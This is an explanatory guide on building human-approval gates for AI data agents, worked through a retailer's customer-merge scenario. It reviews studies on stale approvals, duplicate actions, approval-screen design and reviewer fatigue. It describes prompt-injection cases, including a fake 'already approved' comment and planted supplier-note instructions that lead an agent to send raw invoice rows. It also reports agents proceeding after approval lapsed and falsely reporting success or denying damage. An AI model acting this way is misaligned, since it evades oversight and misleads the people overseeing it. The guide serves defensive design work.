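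Exporting personal data is even harder to undo, because deleting the original file leaves every downloaded copy in place. Staging also doesn't limit who can read data. A branch holds the same names and addresses as the live table, so it needs the same row filters and column masks.

People may also have acted on a wrong report before anyone corrects it. If finance paid bonuses or ordered stock using the wrong revenue total, restoring the table won't recover the money. Lineage can show which reports used the table, but not what readers did in response. The retailer can keep a list of recipients and ask them, and it can schedule bonus payments a few days after the report to give finance time to find errors.

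## Pausing for approval and resuming safely

In the retailer's example, the approval request for the merge goes out at 8:02, and both approvers have agreed by 8:09. The orchestrator has to hold the job for those seven minutes and then run exactly what they approved, once. Meanwhile its server may restart and customers keep changing the data. On another day, nobody might answer at all. An approval gate that can handle this has eight steps:

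1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as the SQL for the merge and the list of tables to publish.
2. Fixed rules classify the action, using the company's rule for when to ask. If it doesn't need approval, it runs immediately.
3. The orchestrator saves the workflow's state: the finished steps, the proposed action, the current table versions, a unique operation key and an expiry time.
4. The orchestrator sends the approval request to the people who may decide.
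5. They approve, edit or reject. An edit creates a new action, which goes back to step 2. A rejection ends the job, and so does silence until the expiry time.
6. After an approval, the orchestrator checks that the action, the data and the approval itself are unchanged.
7. The orchestrator executes the action once, under its operation key.
8. The orchestrator records the outcome for the audit log and continues with the next step.

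The same gate in pseudocode:

```
gate(action):
    if not needs_approval(action):
        return run(action)

    request = save(state, action, table_versions, new_key, expiry)
    reply = send_and_wait(request)

    if reply is "reject" or reply is missing:
        return record(request, "not run")
    if reply is "edit":
        return gate(reply.edited_action)
    if no_longer_valid(request):
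        return gate(updated(action))

    result = run_once(request.key, action)
    return record(request, result)
```

Because the state is saved, no program has to keep running while people decide. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building agents on the company's cloud platform, describes approvals that can stay open for months. For agents that write code to call their tools, Cloudflare saves the pending call and its values. After approval, it reruns the agent's code from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them.

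LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, instead restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code emails finance about the merge, finance gets the email twice. Developers can avoid this by putting the pause at the start of a step and any code with side effects after the pause.

### Keeping the gate outside the model

The retailer could instruct the agent to ask before merging customers. The agent would usually comply, but nothing would force it to. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends asking for user confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection. If a customer has typed "this merge is already approved" into a comment field, an agent that decides for itself whether to ask might skip the request.

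The gate therefore belongs in the orchestrator, which is ordinary code. The credential for publishing to the live tables should become available only after step 6, so that the agent can't publish any other way. The agent also shouldn't have a tool for answering approval requests. Cloudflare's sample web page sends the approver's name as plain text, "admin". That is fine for a demonstration, but a real gate has to take the name from the company's login system. Otherwise, anyone who can call the function can approve under someone else's name.

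Developers can easily make this mistake by turning approval into a tool. In an example for AgentCore, Amazon's current service for running agents, AWS defines a tool called `approve_purchase`, which the agent calls to request a person's approval. If the agent has another tool that makes purchases, it can call that one without requesting approval. The retailer should instead put the pause in the tool that publishes the merge.

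### How much one approval covers

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Most were coding or general-purpose agents rather than data copilots. Fifteen could pause for approval during a run, and they differed in how much a single approval covered.

| One approval covers | Example in the survey | Possible use for the retailer |
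|---|---|---|
| One command or tool call | Claude Code's default setting | The merge and the email |
| A plan | Devin, a coding agent | The definitions, the matching rule and the recipients |
| A whole session | GitHub's Copilot CLI | Read-only queries |
| A step outside a protected area | OpenAI's Codex, which asks when an action would leave its sandbox | Publishing from the branch to the live tables |

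The approach in the last row suits data work well because a branch can serve as the protected area. The copilot can try ten matching rules on a branch without approval, and people only have to approve or reject the one it wants to publish. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. Any action that sends data out still needs its own approval step.

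The systems also differ in the responses they offer. The simplest requests allow only yes or no. The most common ones also let the approver save the answer for next time, with an option such as "always allow". LangChain lets the approver edit the action's values as well, and Devin lets reviewers attach comments to a plan. A yes-or-no request would be frustrating for the merge. If the head of customer service wants the rule to compare dates of birth too, they need a way to tell the agent, or it has to guess why they refused.

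Editing has its own risk because the new values have not gone through the earlier checks. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee with five days of leave who asks for three. The agent checks the balance and shows a form, and the employee changes the three to 100. Only the software that books the leave can still catch this. An edit therefore returns to step 2 of the gate, and if the head of customer service edits the matching rule after the data engineer has approved it, the engineer has to approve the new version.

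Remembered approvals tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that most systems let users add permissions during a session but rarely remove them, and only two supported narrowing them. Snowflake's CoCo, which the survey doesn't list, has a command that clears every remembered approval on a machine. The retailer could run it each quarter, before the merge.

Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable, partly because none of the 21 systems relied on a model to check actions against the user's original request. That evidence is now out of date, since Databricks' auto-approve and CoCo's auto mode both make this kind of check. Their other argument, which holds up better, is that a model can't recover a preference the user never expressed, such as whether a father and son should share a customer record.

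### Tying approval to the exact action

The retailer's gate should treat a changed action as a new request, as Snowflake's CoCo does with a changed SQL statement. Suppose the manager approves this call:

```
CALL merge_customers('email_and_name')
```

The agent then sends `CALL merge_customers('email')`, which would merge 61,000 records instead of 42,000. An approval for "merging customers" would also cover this call, but an approval for the exact earlier statement would not.

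An orchestrator can make this comparison with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text of the action. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. The orchestrator saves the fingerprint with the request and recalculates it just before execution.

If someone rewrites the `merge_customers` procedure after the approval, the same call text will run new code. The fingerprint should therefore include the procedure's code and any settings it reads.

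Deployed products have failed in both ways. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent executed, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The advisories can't show how often these failures occur, since they include only flaws that someone found and reported.

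### The merge runs twice

At 8:09 the orchestrator starts the approved merge. The warehouse finishes it, but the orchestrator's server restarts before recording the outcome. The saved state still lists the merge as approved but not yet run, so the orchestrator runs it again.

A second merge can do harm even though most of the duplicates are already gone. The job begins by saving the live tables as "before merge", so the second run replaces that copy with the merged tables, and the retailer loses the version it would need to undo the merge. If the email step runs twice, finance receives two reports.

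The remedy is the unique operation key from step 3. The orchestrator writes the key to a small table in the same transaction as the merge, so the database saves both or neither. A second attempt with the same key then fails, provided the database itself enforces uniqueness. Some data warehouses let users declare a column unique without enforcing it, so the retailer should test that a repeated key stops the merge.

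The key also has to stay the same after a restart. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a block of time. With hourly blocks, a merge that starts at 8:59 and restarts at 9:01 would get a new key and could run twice. But if the time were left out, next quarter's identical merge would look like a repeat. It is safer to create a random key once, when the agent proposes the action, and save it with the request.

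Checking whether the action has already happened is a weaker remedy. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services, including email, billing and a database, in 25,930 runs. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked first, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in transit, they found nothing, tried again and caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs.

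Li proves that better checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose the copilot sends the report at 9:00 and gets no reply. Either the message is lost, or it is stuck in a queue and will go out at 9:30. Until 9:30, the sent folder looks the same in both cases. A copilot that resends a lost message at 9:10 will therefore also resend the delayed one, and finance will get two copies. Waiting works only if the copilot knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish that limit.

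Operation keys worked much better. When every simulated service accepted them, the models used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the model had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of tasks completed without duplicates rose to 99%. Li introduced the faults behind these rates deliberately, so duplicates should be much rarer in ordinary use. But the comparison is a strong reason for the orchestrator, rather than the agent, to manage the keys.

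Some email services don't accept keys. If the retailer's doesn't and it's unclear whether a send succeeded, the orchestrator should stop and have someone ask a recipient whether the report arrived. It shouldn't rely on the agent's account, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### New records arrive before the approval

Suppose the request goes out at 8:02, and at 8:05 a delayed load from the web shop adds 30,000 customer records. The approvers, who saw results for the old data, agree at 8:09. The SQL hasn't changed, so its fingerprint still matches. But the rule now matches 51,880 records, more than the plan's limit of 45,000.

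The orchestrator handles this with a version check. It saved the table versions with the request, and at step 6 it compares them with the current versions. If they differ, it repeats the run and the tests on a fresh branch. The approval holds only if the new results stay within the approved plan. Here the count is out of range, so the orchestrator sends a new request that shows both counts and explains that the web shop's records arrived between the two runs.

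The orchestrator can avoid pausing edits before publication by having the database publish only if the live tables still have the versions the orchestrator just tested. The database then checks the versions and makes the change in one operation, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorization.

The approval may also have changed. For example, the head of customer service might approve the merge for Monday's data, approve a new request on Tuesday because the data has changed, then notice a problem and withdraw the second approval. If the orchestrator checks separately for a valid approval and for a request that matches the current data, Monday's approval passes the first check and Tuesday's request passes the second. The orchestrator would then publish a merge that nobody currently approves. To prevent this, each approval should include the data version it covers, and a single approval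 has to pass every check.

The retailer can't leave these checks to the agent. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval lapsed before the final step, with instructions that stated the authorization rule. The three strongest models almost always stopped if they were notified in time. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. In a test with coding agents, a service that checked only the code version accepted all 12 releases whose approval had been revoked, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average.

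Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, built a similar check and replayed 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, something invalidated the approval after a person gave it. The system stopped 14 of these actions in time and had to compensate for the other afterwards, which shows that a change can come too late for any check to catch. The system they compared it with never rechecked approvals, so the test shows how such a check works, but not whether it works better than other designs.

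### Nobody answers

On another morning, the head of customer service is ill and hasn't arranged a deputy. If the gate has no time limit, the request stays open. LangChain waits indefinitely by default, and a workflow in AWS Step Functions, Amazon's service for running multi-step processes, can wait for up to a year. Someone clearing old messages in March could approve a merge requested in January.

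The remedy is an expiry time, after which approval no longer triggers the action. For the retailer, the request could go out at 8:02, with a reminder at nine, escalation to a second authorised approver at ten, and expiry at eleven. The orchestrator then closes the request, deletes the branch and tells the manager that the merge didn't run. Clicking Approve at two o'clock has no effect. Cloudflare's example for expense claims has a reminder after four hours, escalation to a manager after a day and expiry after a week, which would be far too late for a report due at noon.

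Leaving a job paused is safe only if it stopped at a point where waiting does no harm. If the orchestrator blocked edits to the customer table before asking for approval, the web shop couldn't register anyone during a three-hour wait. This is another reason to block edits only after approval.

The manager may still want the revenue report by noon. The merge shouldn't change revenue, so the report doesn't depend on it. The copilot can propose a shorter plan that rebuilds the revenue table, sends the report, and leaves the merge until next week. The copilot shouldn't switch to that plan on its own, because the manager approved a report based on merged records and may also have promised finance a customer count.

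### Approval tools on AWS

Amazon offers three ways to build such a pause, each suited to different approvers. Two belong to Amazon Bedrock Agents, its older agent service. User confirmation shows the user a function and its values, and runs the function only if the user confirms. Return of control hands the proposed call to the company's own application, which can let the user edit the call and must then execute it itself. The third, the Step Functions callback, pauses a whole workflow until another program returns a code called a task token.

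| | User confirmation | Return of control | Step Functions callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible replies | Confirm or deny | Whatever the application offers, including edits | Whatever the approval application offers |
| What it covers | One function | Every function in a group | One workflow step |
| Who executes the action | The agent service | The company's application | The workflow, in its next step |
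| Who handles timeouts | The company's application | The company's application | Step Functions, if the developer sets a limit |
| Best for | A requester who only needs to say yes or no | A requester who may need to correct details | A separate reviewer |

For the retailer, user confirmation would be enough when the manager starts a routine rebuild of a table they own. Return of control would suit the email, since the manager could remove a recipient before it goes out. Both methods assume that the person who made the request is still using the application.

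The merge needs the callback because its approvers weren't part of the conversation. Step Functions creates a token and sends it to an approval application, which notifies the head of customer service. When they decide, the application returns the token with a success or failure message. According to AWS, the application holds the credentials for returning the token, so approvers don't need access to Step Functions.

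AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* states that the callback works only in Standard workflows, not Express ones. The token has to come back from the same AWS account, which matters if the approval application runs in another one. Developers can also set a time limit shorter than a year. In AWS's example, the step fails if nothing arrives within ten minutes, and the workflow can then notify a deputy or cancel the job.

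A returned token confirms only that the approval application sent an answer. The customer table may have changed during the pause, so the workflow still needs a version check and an operation key before it publishes the merge.

The first two options are no longer available to new customers in their original form. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* explains that the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. Its replacement, AgentCore, has inline functions, which pause the agent and return the call to the company's code, much as return of control does. AWS has also connected AgentCore to Step Functions, so a workflow can run an agent, wait for a separate reviewer and then continue.

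### When new events change the plan

So far, only the data has changed during the wait, but new information can also change what the copilot should do. At 8:05, while the merge is waiting for approval, customer service might report that many families share one email address. If the copilot treats this as a separate task, it may start work on a better matching rule while the approvers are still reviewing the old one.

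In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) studied this kind of problem at SAP, the business software company, by simulating a stream of business events and up to 200 specialist agents. The Task Manager used a language model to judge whether each event was a new task or belonged to an existing one. Related events entered the active plan at the next checkpoint, which came after a set number of calls to other agents. The planner could then revise the remaining steps and keep the finished work.

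With 200 agents, combining related events raised the completeness of the final answers from 35% to 56%. A second system, which decided each step as it went, improved from 34% to 57%. The Task Manager could also interrupt routine work for urgent events, which cut the wait for those events by between 14% and 75%. The completeness score counted expected facts and didn't penalise false ones, so it can't show whether combining events introduced errors. The simulated agents responded faster than real ones would, so the waiting times are hard to apply elsewhere.

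Dhanyamraju and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pause the affected task, keep its state and resume only after an authorised response, though their study didn't test approvals. They would let specialist agents, such as a finance agent that enforces payment limits, judge whether an action is safe. If that specialist is a language model, its limits, like any other gate, need to be enforced in code that it can't skip.

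For the retailer, an event can change the plan, but approval of the old version should not carry over to the new one. The report about shared email addresses affects the matching rule, so the orchestrator should withdraw the pending merge request at once and send another when the new rule is ready. If some of last week's returns arrive late, the revenue total changes but the matching rule doesn't, so the merge request can stay open. The copilot then rebuilds the revenue table before it asks to send the email.

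This works only if the orchestrator can receive events while it waits for a person. SAP's test system couldn't interrupt a task during a call to another agent, which Dhanyamraju and colleagues list as an open problem. An approval can take all morning, much longer than the minute a call to an agent may take, so the head of customer service could approve the old rule hours after their own team reported what was wrong with it.

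## What to show the person who approves

An approver can receive an up-to-date request for an exact action and still lack the fact that would make them refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has planted instructions in a supplier's note, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

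The retailer could have the same problem without an attacker if the copilot copies the customer rows it profiled into a "supporting data" sheet in the revenue report. Emailing the report to finance would then share customer data that nobody meant to send, even though the manager approved every step.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a forbidden recipient, is visible in the action itself. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that approving actions one at a time can't guarantee that the whole sequence complies with a policy. In 22 of 60 test runs, the agent exceeded the user's consent through steps that were each acceptable. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combined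 steps eliminated the problem.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it describes the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. In the auditor example, this description shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it if it were sent. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the description.

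Their November 2026 study compared the ledger with three other screens. The first, a conventional request, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant ones.

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions. The tasks were office work involving email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

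| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Time-ordered log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Linked consequences (the ledger) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

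Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional request, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. That last difference is uncertain. After adjusting for the task, its length and its position in the session, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the ledger may prevent many more unsafe approvals than the log, or no more. The researchers didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publish their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

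People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. They also answered 81.7% of questions about the situation correctly with the ledger, against 76.7% with the log, but this difference could be due to chance. Deciding with either screen took at least twice as long as with the conventional request and felt much more demanding.

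Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal office work. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, they would stop four or five of the unsafe requests and refuse about 80 good ones with the conventional request. With the ledger, they would stop seven or eight and refuse about 140. If each wrong refusal costs $20, as in the earlier decision rule, each additional unsafe request stopped with the ledger costs about $375. That is well worth paying to prevent a merge that could lose $15,000, but only roughly breaks even for a $400 rebuild of the revenue table. In practice, people who rarely see an unsafe request would probably approve more requests, both safe and unsafe.

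The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for these cases and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, which they haven't tested. The retailer's job has such a chain, running from the customer records through the revenue table to the email.

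### Tracing what a file was made from

The statement on the screen can't come from the agent, which may not know that it followed an attacker's instructions. The ledger uses a separate recorder that logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects. A lineage tracker then connects the files. If the agent writes a new file z from inputs x and y, the tracker applies the rule

L(z) ⊇ L(x) ∪ L(y)

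where L is the set of everything a file descends from. The new file inherits the ancestry of all its inputs, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. In the auditor example, `report.csv` therefore stays connected to the raw invoice rows even if the agent renames it or converts it to another format.

This rule is deliberately cautious, and by itself it would be useless for data work. Even a sheet of revenue totals is derived from individual customers' orders, so a ban on sending anything derived from those orders would block every revenue report. The monitor therefore has to check how the agent made the file as well as which data it used. It compares the recorded derivation with a restriction such as "summary totals only", which the retailer has to write down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes lineage from provenance, which also covers ownership and rights.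 A query log can provide the lineage, but the rule that customer rows must stay in the company has to come from a person or a contract.

The monitor gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so missing evidence doesn't count as safe.

Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, without people, on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with 120 attack runs each. When the software approved everything, the models carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 runs. When it blocked violations and unknowns, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

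In another test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alerts in 120 legitimate cases. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 without the lineage links and 16 without its memory of earlier steps. Without the comparison with the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts. A general warning that a file contains sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's instruction.

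These results come from scripted variations on 24 attack scenarios, and they depend on a complete record. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown cut the share of legitimate work completed to 76.7%. Companies should expect such gaps. If a manager downloads customer rows to a laptop and uploads them again under a new name, the warehouse no longer has a record of where they came from.

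The tests suggest that when software can establish that an action breaks a rule, the orchestrator should block it rather than rely on a busy person to notice. People are more useful when the verdict is "unknown", provided the request explains what is missing. However, participants in the user study saw only correct statements, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a confident statement that was wrong.

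### Requests that hide the effect

Even a single command can be impossible to judge from its text. Zhong and colleagues, whose file system stages an agent's changes, also examined what caused the damage in 290 reports about coding agents. In 31 reports, an approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One request asked the user to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the script. In another case, the agent only had to replace one word in a file, but the request contained a long line of code with error handling and a search. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no approval screen could have helped. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to the many requests that people can't assess.

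These counts show how approval fails but not how often, because people rarely post about an approval that went well. The reports also mix 158 real incidents with 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The researchers collected these 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from the issue pages of software projects on GitHub and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. They labelled 100 reports themselves, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

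A better request shows what the command did in a trial run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a standard command for deleting temporary build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another with different settings it deletes the source code. The paper's system runs each command in a sealed copy of the project, summarises the effects, and gives the summary to a language model that acts as an automatic reviewer.

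The new system was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage to files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same command, and the new system blocked 1% of these. Showing the reviewer a prediction of the effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while showing the observed effects reduced both. These results show that the effects contain information the command lacks, but the reviewer was a model, and people might not read the summary as carefully.

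A database update can also have hidden effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves an update that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The update does that, but it also sets off a trigger, a small program that runs automatically after certain changes, which adds a notification that the application didn't approve. The paper's software holds the transaction open, lists every change and undoes everything if the list differs from the approved one. A comparison that only counts changed rows would catch the extra notification but not a wrong value in the right row, so the software can also compare values.

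The facts should come from the database rather than the copilot's summary. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small open models on nine database systems. In at least a fifth of the trials that caused damage, the agent gave no usable report, usually because it had reached its turn limit. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write overlooked or denied the damage. Larger models probably report more reliably, but the retailer has no reason to depend on that when the database can count the rows.

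### A screen for the retailer's merge

Suppose the manager's original request included the instruction "Keep family members separate." The copilot has finished the merge on a branch, and the head of customer service receives this request:

```
The agent wants to run:
CALL merge_customers('email_and_name')

[Allow]  [Skip]
```

The statement is exact, but it's almost useless for deciding whether to approve it. The approver can't see how many customers it affects, what the procedure does to their orders, or that the manager mentioned families. The approver would probably allow it, since it resembles what the manager asked for.

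A fuller request for the same merge could look like this:

| On the screen | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original restriction | "Keep family members separate." | The manager's saved request |
| Exact statement | `CALL merge_customers('email_and_name')`, with a link to the procedure's code. Approval publishes the customers, orders and revenue tables from the branch | The orchestrator |
| Rows affected | 42,180 records become 20,700, so 21,480 disappear. 40,310 orders get a new customer number | A comparison of the branch with the live data |
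| Before and after | Before: John Smith, born 1961, 14 orders, and John Smith, born 1989, 3 orders. After: one John Smith, 17 orders. The approver can open 11 similar cases and 50 random ones | The same comparison |
| Downstream reports | 30 reports and systems, including the complaints desk and the automatic credit check | Lineage |
| Recovery option | The "before merge" version, kept until next quarter's report is done. Restoring it erases later orders and edits, unless an engineer uses the saved list of changes instead | The database |
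| Missing evidence | 6,200 of the 20,700 merged customers lack a date of birth on at least one record, so the check for different people skipped them | The test results |

The screen would show the consequence above the buttons: "This merge combines 20,700 groups of records. In 12 groups, the dates of birth differ." Some of these differences may be typing errors, so software can't settle whether the merge breaks the manager's instruction. But the head of customer service could look at the 12 cases, recognise a father and son, and ask for a rule that also compares dates of birth.

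The missing evidence matters because a reviewer could mistake the 12 wrong merges for a short, complete list. The check covered only 14,500 groups. If the 6,200 unchecked groups combine different people at the same rate, they contain about five more wrong merges. Wu and colleagues similarly include in each summary how much the system observed, and they tell the reviewer that the absence of an observed effect doesn't prove safety.

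Passing tests need similar treatment. The retailer's revenue test passes even when the merge combines a father with his son, because their purchases still add up to the same amount. A green tick next to "revenue check" could reassure the approver about a problem that the check can't detect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 people supervising a coding agent often felt confident while missing faults that had passed the available checks. Some had run only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. The retailer's screen could label the test "finds lost orders, not wrongly matched people".

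A row comparison like the one Gou and colleagues built can supply the samples. Nobody can read all 21,480 removed records and 40,310 changed orders, so software has to choose a few. The software should keep the suspicious pairs separate from the random ones, because an approver who sees them mixed together can't estimate how common the problem is.

The downstream list has to include reports that never display a customer number but use it to match orders with customers, because a wrong match can change a figure without raising an error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tests whether agents can trace such silent errors to their source, and its list of faults includes a wrong join key (the column used to match rows between tables). The retailer should therefore list every report that reads the changed tables, even if the merge won't affect some of them.

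The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what happened. The restriction and the recovery option address the first two concerns directly, and saving the whole screen with the decision helps with the third.

A well-organised screen may make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with an agent that browses the web. Across three studies with 12 people each, participants missed small errors in long lists of the agent's steps, and when they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the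 agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before. The retailer's screen should therefore leave out the copilot's account of how carefully it worked and let the approver open the evidence behind each entry.

A screen this detailed is practical for only a few decisions a day, given the effort the ledger and the log required. For a routine rebuild of the revenue table, one line with the old total, the new total and the number of rows is enough. Keeping reviewers attentive over long sessions is a separate problem.

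The email needs its own screen, which gives the recovery option as "none" and shows the report itself as the sample. The most important entry lists each sheet in the attachment, the tables it came from, and whether it contains totals or individual rows. The approver would then see a "supporting data" sheet with 42,180 customers' names and addresses listed before anyone in finance received it.

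## How often reviewers catch harmful actions

A clear approval screen helps only if the approver reads it, and people who answer dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading, which security researchers call approval fatigue. The value of an approval gate therefore depends on how often reviewers catch harmful actions. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, and the largest study comes from a company that sells a coding agent.

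### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In the study behind the 13.6% figure used earlier, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

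Only 143 testers stopped the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

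The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so combining them helped less than it would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking Approve. Developers protecting their own code might do better. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The task was coding, and judging a shell command is different from judging a summary of merged customers. Anthropic published the study when it made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

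The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of this drop. If the timing of the dangerous command wasn't random, some of the drop could also reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone wouldn't have made them good reviewers.

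### A model of limited attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 simulation of a tiring reviewer, gives fatigue a formula. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

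The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of most of them, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. With a lower threshold, fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the reviewer tires sooner.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
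|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

All of these results come from a model, and reviewing everything performs worse because the formula assumes that people tire in this way. The results also don't support asking the reviewer about only a handful of actions, since even the safest policy sent about two-thirds of this difficult set for review.

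The model may also overestimate how much rest helps. It assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every harmful action, but Anthropic's fresh testers caught only about 17%. If real reviewers start that low, sending them fewer requests can at best keep them there, so the company also has to improve what they see.

### Why a rejection rate isn't a catch rate

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans. It interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reviewing. That may well be true, but the approval rate isn't enough to show this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

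Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, 20 of which are harmful. The first rejects 18 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones. The second rejects 1 harmful request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first catches 90% of the harmful ones and the second catches 5%. Calculating these catch rates requires knowing which requests were harmful.

The 39% rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. A user may reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones. The high rate suggests that people engage with plans, which is a reason to put important choices in them, but it does not suggest that people find the faults.

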